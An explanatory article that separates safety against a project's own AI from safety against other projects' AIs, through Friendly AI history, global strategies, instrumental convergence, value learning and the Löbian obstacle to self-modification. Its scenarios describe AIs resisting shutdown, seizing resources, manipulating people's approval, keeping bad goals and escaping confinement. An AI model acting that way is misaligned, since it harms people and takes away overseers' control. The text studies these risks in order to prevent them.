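# Internal and external safety for a friendly AI: guarding against its own errors and against other AIs

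## What internal and external safety mean

A Friendly AI is an artificial intelligence whose goals and conduct reliably benefit humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, coined the term. He used "friendly" in a technical sense, to describe how a system affects people rather than how pleasant its manner is. Anyone who tries to build such a system faces two dangers. Their own system may do harm that nobody intended, and someone else's AI may do harm even if theirs behaves well.

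*Why We Need Friendly AI* gives a case that separates these dangers. A team builds an AI at or above the human level and confines it, with no access to the internet. Suppose the confinement holds, though there is reason to doubt that it would, since it pits human intelligence against superhuman intelligence. Other teams are then probably not far behind, and they may be less careful. Governments will recognise the AI as a powerful tool, and a race to be the first nation with such an advantage may reward speed over safety. Even if the confined AI hurts nobody, another team's AI may still hurt everybody, and confining the first does nothing to prevent that.

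Internal safety is protection against unintended harm from a project's own AI. External safety is protection against harm from AIs that other people build, steal, misuse or lose control of. A project can have either one without the other. For example, it might get far enough ahead to prevent every competing AI, then find that the system it used for this has goals that conflict with human survival.

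Harm is internal or external depending on whose AI causes it. If the project's AI builds a more capable successor, harm from the successor is internal. If thieves copy the AI and run it elsewhere, the copy is an external danger, even though the project wrote its code. A government takeover could also turn the project's AI into an external danger. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, predicted that if Yudkowsky's small institute developed true AI first, the US government would take over the project and threaten to imprison staff who continued or publicised the work. He cited the precedent of George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977 and, by Hibbard's account, got the same response.

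### Friendly AI, superintelligence and self-improvement

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly book-length design document, gives the fullest early definition of Friendly AI. It defines Friendly AI as AI whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them, once the AI is advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition also covers far more advanced systems, which limits what counts as a solution. A designer may not rely on the AI's limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a safeguard may work well for a time and then fail completely. A designer also should not assume that people can restrain the system by force.

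Friendliness in this sense describes how an AI behaves. Designers need not copy the human instinct for friendship, and according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, such an AI need not be personable, compassionate or even sentient. What it should do depends on its job and on the facts. Yudkowsky imagines a planet whose politicians fight bitterly over whether cars should drive on the left or the right. A Friendly traffic controller would choose whichever side produces fewer accidents, because both parties ultimately want that, and nobody would have to program the answer beforehand. Yudkowsky gave no finished definition of good conduct, though. He wrote his short summary, an end to involuntary pain, death, coercion and stupidity, for human readers and did not expect a young AI to understand it.

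Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a 2008 book chapter, which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe in a passage of their AI textbook quoted in Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*. On their reading, designers should build friendliness in from the start, but should also accept that their designs may contain mistakes and that the machine will learn and change. Designers then have to set up a mechanism for AI systems to evolve under checks and balances, and give the systems utility functions (rules that score outcomes by desirability) that stay friendly through the changes. Since about 2015, researchers have mostly spoken of "AI alignment" rather than "friendly AI", according to LessWrong's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*.

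An Unfriendly AI is a powerful AI whose goals conflict with human survival or welfare, even if it isn't hostile. The usual example is an AI that is asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture in mathematics, and converts the whole Solar System into computing material to do so, including the people in it. In 2001 Yudkowsky treated this as a story that sceptics tell. He replied that it shocks an audience only because they can all see that the result is unfriendly. He argued that the necessary judgement therefore exists in human minds, and that an AI that fully understood it might need no compromises in its design. This reply is incomplete, because an AI could understand the judgement and not act on it.

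The LessWrong Wiki describes many systems as neither Friendly nor Unfriendly, including AIs too weak to count as superintelligences, systems that might only answer questions and whose effects depend on who is asking, and systems that are dangerous now but on course to become Friendly.

A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in virtually every field. Self-improvement means an AI changing its own design or building a more capable successor. The statistician I. J. Good connected the two in 1965. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, summarizes his proposal: machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then notice further improvements, and would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this the intelligence explosion.

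*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014) surveys proposals about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above the human level across many domains. It describes three other routes to a similar jump. A conceptual breakthrough might let AGIs run on far less hardware. AGIs might use fast computers to design faster ones. Or they might become intelligent enough to improve their own software at an increasing rate. Copies of an AGI would be cheap even if the original was very expensive to develop.

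Self-improvement makes failures of both internal and external safety more serious. The internal risk is that goals that were right at the start may not survive every later change. The external risk is that a rival that reaches the threshold slightly earlier may become too strong for anyone to stop. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself has much the same reasons as humans to fear more capable systems, including its own improved successors. He concludes that self-improvement is less likely than most models assume, and that regulators should put more effort into the other risks of AI. If he is right, a sudden runaway leader is less probable, but the external danger would remain because human developers can keep improving a system whatever its own goals favour, and can misuse one that never improves at all.

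### Five requirements, sorted by danger

The distinction appears in nearly its present words in The Daily Omnivore's *Friendly AI*, a blog summary from October 2011. A Friendly AI has to protect humanity "internally", against unintended consequences of the AI itself, and "externally", against AIs that are not Friendly, whatever their source. Five requirements follow:

1. Friendliness, meaning sympathetic feelings towards humanity and all life.
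2. Conservation of friendliness, meaning that the AI passes its values on to its offspring.
3. Intelligence.
4. Self-improvement.
5. First-mover advantage: the first general, goal-driven, self-improving AI "wins", because it is powerful enough to keep any AI with competing goals from emerging.

The list probably comes from Wikipedia's article of the time. Whole passages of the summary appear almost word for word in an archived version of the article with references from 2014, though Wikipedia had by then dropped the five requirements. On a forum for the role-playing game Eclipse Phase, a user called root gave a fuller wording of the opening items in *Friendly Seed Artificial Intelligence* and credited "an old archive". That version also requires the AI to seek the best interests of humanity and all life, and to want to pass on its value system. The list therefore has little authority as a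 source, but it is still a useful inventory because each item addresses an identifiable danger.

Friendliness and its conservation address the internal danger. An AI with the right values does not set out to harm people, and if it passes those values on, its successor won't either. Friendliness also extends to external safety. According to the Daily Omnivore summary, a Friendly AI would also try to ensure that other people's AIs want no harm to come to humans, but this protects people only if the AI has the means to do it.

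An AI needs intelligence for internal safety, to foresee the side effects of its own actions, and for external safety, to anticipate a hostile rival. Self-improvement mostly serves external safety, by keeping the project's AI from falling behind. It threatens internal safety because each change could make the AI's goals drift, so the list includes conservation of friendliness to contain that risk. First-mover advantage serves only external safety.

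First-mover advantage helps an AI with any goal, good or bad. An AI whose goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis would gain as much from arriving first as a Friendly one, and could make its own bad goals permanent. The list also bases external safety solely on the superiority of one machine. It leaves out treaties, defences against an AI that already exists, and cooperation between projects.

Yudkowsky's own list, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), was shorter and almost entirely about internal safety. He named three problems: keeping a well-specified target constant in a goal system that modifies itself, choosing something nice to do with the AI, and designing a framework for the target that does not automatically wipe out the human species. He called the framework the hard part. He had been more optimistic in 2001, when he expected Friendliness to take at most a tenth as many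 programmer-hours as the rest of the AI. He mentioned other people's AIs only as a deadline, since the project has to finish all this work before anyone else throws together a system that does nothing but improve itself. He thought careless builders had the easier job, because more computing power helps people who proceed by blind trial but does not help with Friendliness.

### Why one safe AI does not end the danger

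Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal was for an AI that works out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. If the answer proved too chaotic to compute, the attempt had to fail visibly and safely. That is sensible internal safety, but in 2005 Hibbard questioned the proposal's external safety, asking how it would prevent others from creating superintelligent minds by different techniques. He thought Yudkowsky's institute was unlikely to be first, given well-funded competition from Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. He did not expect politics to provide the missing protection either, because voters would gain too much from increasingly intelligent information systems to support a halt.

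Yudkowsky had described the problem himself in 2001. He imagined a future in which each new self-improving AI becomes the operating system of its own community, so that people can live under the definition of Friendliness they prefer. Most of these AIs are good, and a few are evil but keep to themselves. Sooner or later one is an aggressor, and it absorbs everyone who is not behind the impregnable defences of an existing superintelligence. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. The argument assumes that new AIs keep arriving and that some people remain without adequate defences. He conceded that either attack or defence could prove stronger at the limit of technology.

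Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, gives the same thought in terms of probability. A fast takeoff is a rapid climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If each AI project carries some risk of an existential catastrophe by that route, the chance of survival decays exponentially until something ends the period of risk. In the simplest version, every project has the same independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, and the chance of surviving *n* projects is

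(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 5 per cent, a figure chosen for illustration, humanity has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten projects and about a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving a hundred. If one of the ten projects achieves perfect internal safety, the chance of survival rises only to about 63 per cent. Real projects share methods and learn from one another's accidents, so their risks are neither equal nor independent, and the chance of survival could fall more slowly than this. But it keeps falling as long as risky projects continue to start. Yudkowsky made a similar guess in 2001 that if computing power became so plentiful that crude methods could win, humanity might survive ten competing first-rank projects, "but not a hundred".

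Dewey looks for strategies that end the period of risk altogether, and finds four classes that plausibly could:

- international coordination;
- a sovereign AI, meaning a superintelligent AI that acts independently on a global scale;
- an AI-empowered project, in which people use AI to gain the necessary power;
- some other decisive technological advantage.

He sets demanding conditions for any of these strategies. A strategy has to cope with governments that may nationalise, regulate or restrict projects. It also has to allow for the extra work of controlling an AI, on top of building one, and for the many projects that will be unable or unwilling to do this extra work. The last condition is an example of the external problem, because publishing a good method of control does not oblige anyone to use it.

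Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, classify proposals by how many AIs they affect. A local solution makes one AI safe, for instance by alignment or by confinement. A global solution ensures that no AI on Earth is dangerous. They sort the global solutions into four groups according to how many AI systems will eventually exist:

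- No AI. Governments ban the technology or restrict something it needs, such as chip factories, of which the world had about 200.
- One AI. The first superintelligent AI prevents the creation of others. Variants include Nick Bostrom's "singleton", a single highest power in the world, and the "AI Nanny", a global control system that does not improve itself.
- A net of AIs. Many AIs balance one another and together stop any single one from taking over.
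- Humans inside AI. Augmented people, or models of human minds, work with the AI or control it from within.

Dewey's classes partly fit this scheme. A sovereign AI and an AI-empowered project are both one-AI solutions, but they differ in whether people stay in command. International coordination could lead to a ban or to a jointly built AI. Dewey's four classes don't include a net of AIs, perhaps because he was looking for a way to end the risk, and a balance of power has to be maintained indefinitely.

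The distinction between local and global solutions differs slightly from the one between internal and external safety. A global solution covers the project's own AI as well as everyone else's, so a complete ban on advanced AI would leave the project with no internal problem to solve. A local solution in a rival's laboratory improves external safety for everyone outside that laboratory. Turchin and colleagues' most useful contribution is to ask how a local solution could become global. They say that either an outside mechanism, such as an international agreement, can spread it, or the first AI that embodies it can become the only global power. They want developers to consider how a local solution would spread before choosing it, because some scale badly or scale only by unethical or dangerous means.

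They also grade the outcomes. They do not accept a world where only one person survives, perhaps in a kind of zoo, or where a remnant rebuilds after the AI has halted or left Earth. A world that avoids catastrophe because no advanced AI exists is acceptable to them, and they consider two outcomes better: civilisation much as it is now with the benefits of AI added, and a superintelligence that fully realises human values.

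### Neighbouring terms

"Internal" and "external" have another common use in this literature. Sotala and Yampolskiy divide the proposals in their survey into societal measures, external constraints on an AGI's behaviour, and AGIs that are safe because of their internal design. Confinement is an external constraint, while value learning, in which a system acquires human values instead of receiving a fixed list, is a form of internal design. Both are ways of restraining a single AI, so a project that keeps its AI in a sealed building has applied an external constraint and gained internal safety. Protection from other people's AIs falls largely under their societal measures, such as regulation.

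Sotala and Yampolskiy end their account of the risk with what they call a frequently forgotten point, that it is not enough for only some AGIs to be safe. A proposal also needs a mechanism by which most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, either start out safe or cannot do considerable harm.

In a post on Overcoming Bias, which appears as "Friendly Projects vs. Products" in the collected debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson distinguished product friendliness, which is about whether AIs will cooperate with their creators or rebel, from project friendliness, which is about how the people who win the race will treat those who lose. Product friendliness within one's own project is close to internal safety. Project friendliness covers only part of external safety. It includes a rival who keeps perfect control of an AI and uses it to dominate everyone else, but not a well-meaning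 rival whose AI escapes control.

Hanson expected internal and external safety to fail for different reasons. Between projects, the obstacle is distrust, and he suggested that rivals merge, share information or buy shares in one another, as businesses do, so that each profits if another wins. Within a project, the obstacle is poor judgement, when people overestimate their control over the AIs they create. He thought projects had fairly strong incentives to avoid this mistake, except where an AI could be extremely destructive. A project might then receive a larger share of the gains from success than of the losses from failure, which gives some grounds for wider regulation.

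Yudkowsky told Hanson that product friendliness was the main concern. Hanson replied in an added note that the difficulty lay in the tails of the distribution of bias among project leaders, with the unusually overconfident leader. If all leaders agreed that the problem was very serious, they would isolate their AIs, test the AIs' values and slow development enough to keep track of it. Hanson suggested that prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes and so pool what they know, might correct this bias better than designing a safe system and advertising it. His argument implies that product friendliness is also an external problem, since a careful project cannot make up for the least careful one by taking more care over its own machine.

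Safety measures for both the project's own AI and other AIs can also be divided by timing. Some shape or prevent an AI before it is switched on, and others act on one already running. A measure that works at one stage may be useless at the other. For example, a ban on building a dangerous AI does little about one that already exists.

| | Before the AI is running | After the AI is running |
|---|---|---|
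| The project's own AI | Give it goals that stay the same when it changes its own design | Confine it without access to the internet |
| Another's AI | Agree internationally to ban or restrict dangerous projects | Use a net of AIs to stop it from taking over |

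## Errors in the AI's own goals, and keeping good goals through self-improvement

An AI can do great harm even if nobody is malicious. In 2008 Yudkowsky divided failed attempts at Friendly AI into two overlapping kinds. In a technical failure, the designers misunderstand their own code, so the system does not work as they think it does. In a philosophical failure, they try to build the wrong thing, so the system would help nobody even if it worked as planned.

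### Technical and philosophical failure

Yudkowsky's example of philosophical failure is a programmer who builds an AI to bring about communism, or any other favourite political system. The programmer believes that people will be happier and richer under the system, which is a factual claim, and judges that this outcome is good. The factual belief may be false. An AI that reasons well can correct such an error, just as an AI built before Copernicus could have worked out that the Earth orbits the Sun. But this programmer gave the AI the goal of bringing about communism, not the goal of making people happier and richer, so the AI has no reason to abandon communism when it learns that people are miserable under it.

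To illustrate technical failure, he told a story about tanks, which he warned may be apocryphal. US Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network also correctly classified all of another 50 of each that they had held back. The Pentagon then found that it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Their test could not reveal this because the held-back photographs had the same flaw.

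Yudkowsky explained in 2001 that the AI that destroys the Solar System to settle the Riemann hypothesis can go wrong in either way. Suppose its real goal is to serve people, and it works on the proof because somebody asked for one. Killing that person defeats the purpose, so the AI would do it only if it failed to look far enough ahead, which is a technical failure. Yudkowsky suggested a safeguard that takes little computation. The AI could estimate how many grams of matter an action would affect, and search much harder for side effects when the number is large. He also expected such mistakes to appear first in harmless forms in the laboratory, and to become rarer as the AI grew more intelligent.

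Suppose instead that the programmers make the proof the AI's only ultimate goal. More intelligence doesn't help, because the AI is making no mistake by its own standard. The programmers wanted the proof as a means to something else. They wanted somebody to read it, and they would not have killed six billion people to get it. The AI's goal leaves out this context because the programmers made their means its ultimate end. Yudkowsky thought nobody sensible would make this mistake so crudely, but he saw subtler versions of it in many proposals to control AIs by making some useful rule absolute.

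### The dispute over human happiness

Hibbard proposed in 2001 that the primary emotion of intelligent machines should be love of humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it.

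Yudkowsky used this proposal as an example of technical failure. A network that has learned to recognize smiling faces may also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as one. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by doing things that please people. Once it is superintelligent and controls its own molecular factories, it could produce far more of what the network counts as smiles by covering the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The AI would therefore seem to work during development and fail only after becoming more intelligent than its programmers, when they could no longer change it without its consent.

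Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, accused Yudkowsky of caring more about drama than truth. He said Yudkowsky had mistaken one particular algorithm for reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns from rewards and its motives are separate from its means. Even that algorithm can learn to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. He also called the scenario contradictory because it requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a drawing from a person.

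The charge of contradiction fails if the part of the system that recognises happiness is separate from the part that plans, and the proposal to hard-wire the recogniser suggests that it is. The planner could know that a drawing is not a person and still produce drawings, because the recogniser counts them as happiness. As Yudkowsky said, programmers do not give the AI their code to judge, since the code *is* the AI. Hibbard is right that anyone who worries about smiley faces can train a network to reject them. The harder cases are those that nobody has thought of, such as a smile caused by a drug or an electrode, and a superintelligent planner would search for these more thoroughly than its designers did.

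By 2004 Hibbard had replaced the proposal with a two-layer design. People's expressions of agreement train the AI to recognise happiness, and the happiness it recognises then trains its actions. People can correct how it recognises happiness as new cases appear, but a powerful AI also has a reason to manipulate their expressions of agreement. Telling the AI to do what its programmers mean has a similar weakness. If they define this as maximising their own satisfaction with the code, a superintelligence could meet the definition by rewriting their brains.

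### Why a small error grows with capability

A simple model shows how an error in an AI's goal can go unnoticed when the AI is weak and be fatal when it is strong. Suppose people need two things, in amounts *x* and *y*, and their welfare is *x* × *y*, so it falls to zero if either runs out. Both amounts start at 1. The designers forget *y* and build an AI that maximises *x*, which it can increase only by converting *y* into *x*. A weak AI that can convert a tenth of *y* raises *x* to 1.1, and welfare falls from 1 to 0.99, which nobody is likely to notice. A stronger AI with the same goal that can convert all of *y* raises *x* to 2, and welfare falls to zero.

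Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave a more general reason to expect trouble from goals that look harmless. He argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves, and self-improving systems will tend to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. He also described drives to protect oneself, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Many goals, including ones that have nothing to do with people, can therefore bring an AI into conflict with people over matter, energy and the off switch.

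*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out the argument as two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so a superintelligent AI could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because those aims help with so many final goals in so many situations. Self-preservation is one such aim, because an agent with a goal for the future can usually do more for it by continuing to exist, even if it places no value on its own survival.

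Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He pointed out that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Designers cannot remove an instrumental reason by leaving an instinct out of the AI, because the reason follows from the AI's goal and its circumstances.

Convergence still allows many exceptions, several of which Yudkowsky listed in 2001, before either paper. An AI whose goal is to end its own existence will not try to survive. An AI that can achieve its goal once and for all has no use for its own existence afterwards. Most importantly, an AI has no reason to pursue an aim that conflicts with its own goal just because that aim suits most possible goals. Turning the Solar System into computers would help with a wide range of goals, but not with protecting the people who live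 there. On this view, convergence describes what an AI is likely to do after its goals have gone wrong, but gives no reason to think that they will go wrong.

Mark Waser raised a different objection in 2008, that ethics is an attractor in the space of intelligent behaviour, so highly capable systems will tend towards it. Cooperation often benefits agents who need one another, but the objection is weakest for a superintelligence that can take what it wants at little risk. Intelligence alone would produce concern for people only if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis were false.

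Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to test the convergence thesis, asking what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He found that such an agent would tend to leave less to chance, keep more choices open for later, and preserve its present desires. He did not find the other tendencies on Bostrom's list, and he concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to the prediction that superintelligence will lead to catastrophe. But a random set of desires is a poor model of an AI trained to finish long and difficult tasks. Such tasks often require money, computing power and uninterrupted operation, so such an AI may have stronger reasons to seek them than an agent with random desires would have on average.

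### Specifying a good goal

One response is to give the AI human values before it improves itself beyond anyone's control. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm use thought experiments from moral philosophy to argue that this is hard because people cannot easily specify what they want. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to give an AI good goals without writing them all down. The AI might work out what people would want on reflection, learn values from what people say and do, or treat its own goal as something it could be wrong about.

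Coherent extrapolated volition, the 2004 scheme that Hibbard criticised for lacking external safety, is the proposal to work out what people would want. Yudkowsky explained it with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Somebody who knows this and hands him box A has not really helped him, because his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B even though his decision is box A. For humanity as a whole, the scheme extrapolates what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. The AI then acts where these extrapolated wishes agree.

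Yudkowsky described three quantities that should make the AI cautious. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, muddle is how far it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. A strong and clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one among 60 per cent, so agreement is not a simple majority. Preventing something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if there were an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand, the AI would have good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes but little reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

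The scheme needs detailed knowledge of people's minds, perhaps including complete readouts of their brain states. It also needs a model of how people influence one another as they grow, which Yudkowsky admitted is probably intractable, and an AI that is already generally intelligent and reliable enough to carry out the extrapolation. A failure in any of these could be hard to notice. Yudkowsky pointed out that someone could call a process "volition-extrapolating" even if it replaced Fred with a potted plant and interpreted the waving of its leaves. People can check an extrapolation that stays close to their present wishes, but the further it goes, the harder it is for them to tell a profound insight from a fault in the program.

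Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, had already found a similar gap in Yudkowsky's 2001 definition of friendliness. An AI could apply that definition only if it knew most humans well enough to separate what they share from their individual personalities, which would take superintelligence. Until then it would learn under values set by its programmers, and Hibbard expected the corporations and governments employing them to choose those values with profit or power in mind. The 2004 scheme narrows the programmers' role but does not remove it, because somebody still has to decide how the extrapolation starts and whose minds it covers.

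Learning values from people avoids having to predict their distant future selves. The AI can learn from their instructions, choices and ratings of its behaviour, and developers already train language models on human ratings. But the same behaviour fits many different values. An AI that watches Fred take box A cannot tell whether he likes box A or wrongly believes that it holds the diamond. More observations would help if his mistakes were random, but a mistake he makes every time looks like a preference. Value learning therefore needs a good model of human error as well as a lot of data. The AI can also fail as the tank classifier did, by learning something that was correlated with human approval in training but stops being correlated with it later.

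According to Alex_Altair's Alignment Forum summary of Yudkowsky's 2001 design, *Creating Friendly AI*, programmers would teach the AI the considerations behind their moral judgements, such as the idea that people count equally. The AI could then predict their answers to new questions and correct answers they had got wrong. This is more robust than imitating their choices if the considerations are right, but the AI needs some standard for deciding whether a programmer or the AI has made a mistake.

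The same design included an early form of uncertainty about the goal. As Alex_Altair explains, if an AI's ultimate goals are correct by definition, any change to them conflicts with those goals. The AI can instead treat them as hypotheses about what friendliness is, assign them probabilities, and use what the programmers tell it as evidence.

Some invented figures show what this changes. Suppose an AI thinks it 90 per cent likely that a plan would do 10 units of good and 10 per cent likely that it would do 1,000 units of harm. The expected value of the plan is

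0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91.

An AI that acts only on its most probable hypothesis goes ahead, expecting to gain 10, while an AI that considers both hypotheses does not go ahead. If the second AI can first ask people who reliably know the answer, it can proceed only when the plan is good and expect to gain 9, minus any loss from asking. It therefore has a reason of its own to consult people and accept correction from them.

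This works only while the AI is uncertain about the right things. If it gives the true goal a probability of zero, no evidence will raise that probability. If it becomes confident in a wrong goal, it has no more reason to ask than an AI that was certain from the start. It also needs to know what counts as evidence. Hibbard complained that the guidelines based on Yudkowsky's design gave no rigorous standard for terms such as "valid", "mistaken" and "programmers' intentions", and uncertainty is of little use if the AI misinterprets these. Even so, this approach limits the damage from designers' errors more than the others do, because the designers do not have to get the goal right before the AI starts to act.

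### The Gandhi argument

Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that an AI with good goals would have reason to keep them even if it could rewrite its own code. He was answering the common objection that giving an AI good goals is pointless because it can remove them. His example was Gandhi, who was free to become evil but did not choose to. Gandhi cared about people, and people would have been hurt if he had become evil, so the change was undesirable by his own values.

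The same reasoning applies to a Friendly AI. It expects its future actions to follow from its goals, so it expects harmful goals to lead to harmful actions. Because those actions are bad by its present goals, it has a reason not to adopt harmful ones. Being able to change its motives does not in itself give it a motive to do so. Yudkowsky gave a personal example in 2008, saying he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy committing murder, because he preferred that other people not die.

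Yudkowsky concluded that designers should not try to lock the goals in place. He wrote, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." A programmer could write code that makes a young AI believe the sky is green, whatever its cameras show. Once the AI can examine its own beliefs, it will find and correct the anomaly. It will likewise discard any design feature it sees no reason to keep, so Friendliness can survive only if the AI itself regards it as desirable.

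For the Gandhi argument to work, the AI has to judge a change by the goals it has now. An AI that cared only about its future satisfaction might give itself a goal that is easy to satisfy. The AI also has to predict correctly what a change will do, and its current goals have to be good. Bostrom observes that almost any agent has a reason to protect its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. An agent that wants only to count sand will protect that goal as carefully as a Friendly AI protects its goal of human welfare. Bad goals can therefore be as stable as good ones, and an early mistake could become permanent.

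Yudkowsky listed the preservation of current goals among the common aims that a Friendly AI should avoid. He wanted the AI to care more about having true goals than about keeping its present ones, as a scientist does with theories, so that it could still discover that its makers had been wrong. An AI can do this if it holds its goals as hypotheses, but that also makes drift easier, because the AI has a legitimate way to change its goals and could use it for a bad reason.

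Bostrom gives four situations in which even a rational agent may change its own final goals:

- Other agents can see its goals, and it can get better deals by adopting goals that they trust, such as keeping its promises.
- Other agents have preferences about its goals, and it wants to satisfy or frustrate them.
- It has a final goal about its own goals, for example to become the kind of agent that is moved by compassion.
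- Part of its utility function costs more to store or process than it is worth, because the situations where that part matters are very unlikely to arise.

Two of these are a particular problem for a Friendly AI. An AI that discards goals that apply only in rare situations might discard a protection that people would need only in an emergency. An AI that bargains with powerful rivals might come to care less about humans to make itself more acceptable to those rivals, so a lack of external safety could damage internal safety.

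### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

The Gandhi argument concerns motives, but an AI that wants to preserve its goals could still damage them by accident while redesigning itself. In 2008 Yudkowsky hoped that mathematical proof would help. Because engineers cannot repair a chip after manufacture, they prove its design correct beforehand, even if it has 155 million transistors. A formal proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. An AI might check changes to its own code in the same way. In 2004 he had called the problem of keeping a goal constant through self-modification relatively straightforward in theory.

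Keeping good goals through self-improvement turned out to be harder than expected. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building successors much like themselves, so that the same pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 is an obstacle to the most straightforward version of such an agent.

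Let *G* be the statement that the agent's goal is achieved, and let *T* be the system of axioms and rules in which the agent writes its proofs. "*T* ⊢ *P*" means that *T* proves the statement *P*. "□*P*" is a statement inside *T* which means that *P* has a proof in *T*. The difficulty then arises as follows:

1. The agent is careful. It takes an action *b* only if *T* ⊢ (*b* → *G*), that is, only if it has proved that the action leads to the goal.
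2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot work out every action of the successor in advance, especially if the successor is more intelligent. It knows only that the successor will have a proof for whatever it does, so for every action *b* that the successor takes, □(*b* → *G*) holds.
3. To approve the successor, the agent has to get from "there is a proof that *b* leads to the goal" to "*b* leads to the goal". For this it needs *T* ⊢ (□*P* → *P*), where *P* is the statement *b* → *G*. In other words, it has to prove in *T* that proofs in *T* can be trusted.
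4. By Löb's theorem, if *T* ⊢ (□*P* → *P*), then *T* ⊢ *P*. If the agent could prove that its proofs about actions are trustworthy, it could therefore prove that every action leads to the goal, including the most foolish ones. If *T* is a sound system, it contains no such proof.
5. The agent therefore cannot approve a successor that reasons in *T*. It can approve one that reasons in a weaker system, which *T* can prove trustworthy. But that successor has the same problem and has to choose a still weaker system for the next one.

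The theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* ⊢ (□*P* → *P*), and let *S* be *T* with the added assumption "not *P*". *S* proves that if *P* had a proof in *T*, *P* would be true. Since *S* also contains "not *P*", it proves that *T* does not prove *P*. But *T* fails to prove *P* exactly when "not *P*" is consistent with *T*, which is when *S* is consistent. So *S* proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. "Not *P*" therefore contradicts *T*, so *T* proves *P*.

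This is a strange result for an agent that is supposed to improve itself, because it can trust only successors that reason less powerfully than it does, and after enough generations they would be able to prove very little. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle within their model but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. They also left open how a self-modifying agent should make decisions based only on probabilities.

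Agents of that kind are the more realistic case. No developer today waits for a proof that a new model shares the old one's goals, and people routinely trust their colleagues' reasoning without proving it sound. The obstacle makes complete certainty about successors much harder to reach, though it does not prevent an AI from building good ones. A project without that certainty has to accept some risk of failure at every step.

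### How small risks add up

Risk builds up over steps of self-improvement as it does over a series of risky projects. If an AI has a probability *p* of keeping its goals intact at each independent step, they survive *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. A 99 per cent chance at each step sounds safe, but after 50 steps it gives

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61.

So there is about a 39 per cent chance that the goals have changed at some point. The table gives the chance that they survive unchanged in other cases.

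| Chance of preserving the goals at each step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% |

To have a 99 per cent chance of keeping its goals through 50 steps, the AI needs a failure rate of no more than about one in 5,000 steps. This assumes that the steps are independent, which is unlikely. If the same method either works every time or fails every time, and has a 99 per cent chance of working, the chance of success after 50 steps is still 99 per cent. If the project notices nine out of ten failures and restores the old goals before it continues, the effective failure rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of success after 50 steps rises from 61 to 95 per cent. The risk would be greater than in the table if a small change in goals made the AI less careful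 about the next one.

### Evidence from current models

Today's AI systems do not rewrite themselves in the way envisioned in these arguments. But their developers constantly retrain them and often train new models on the output of old ones, so researchers can measure how a single step changes a model's behaviour.

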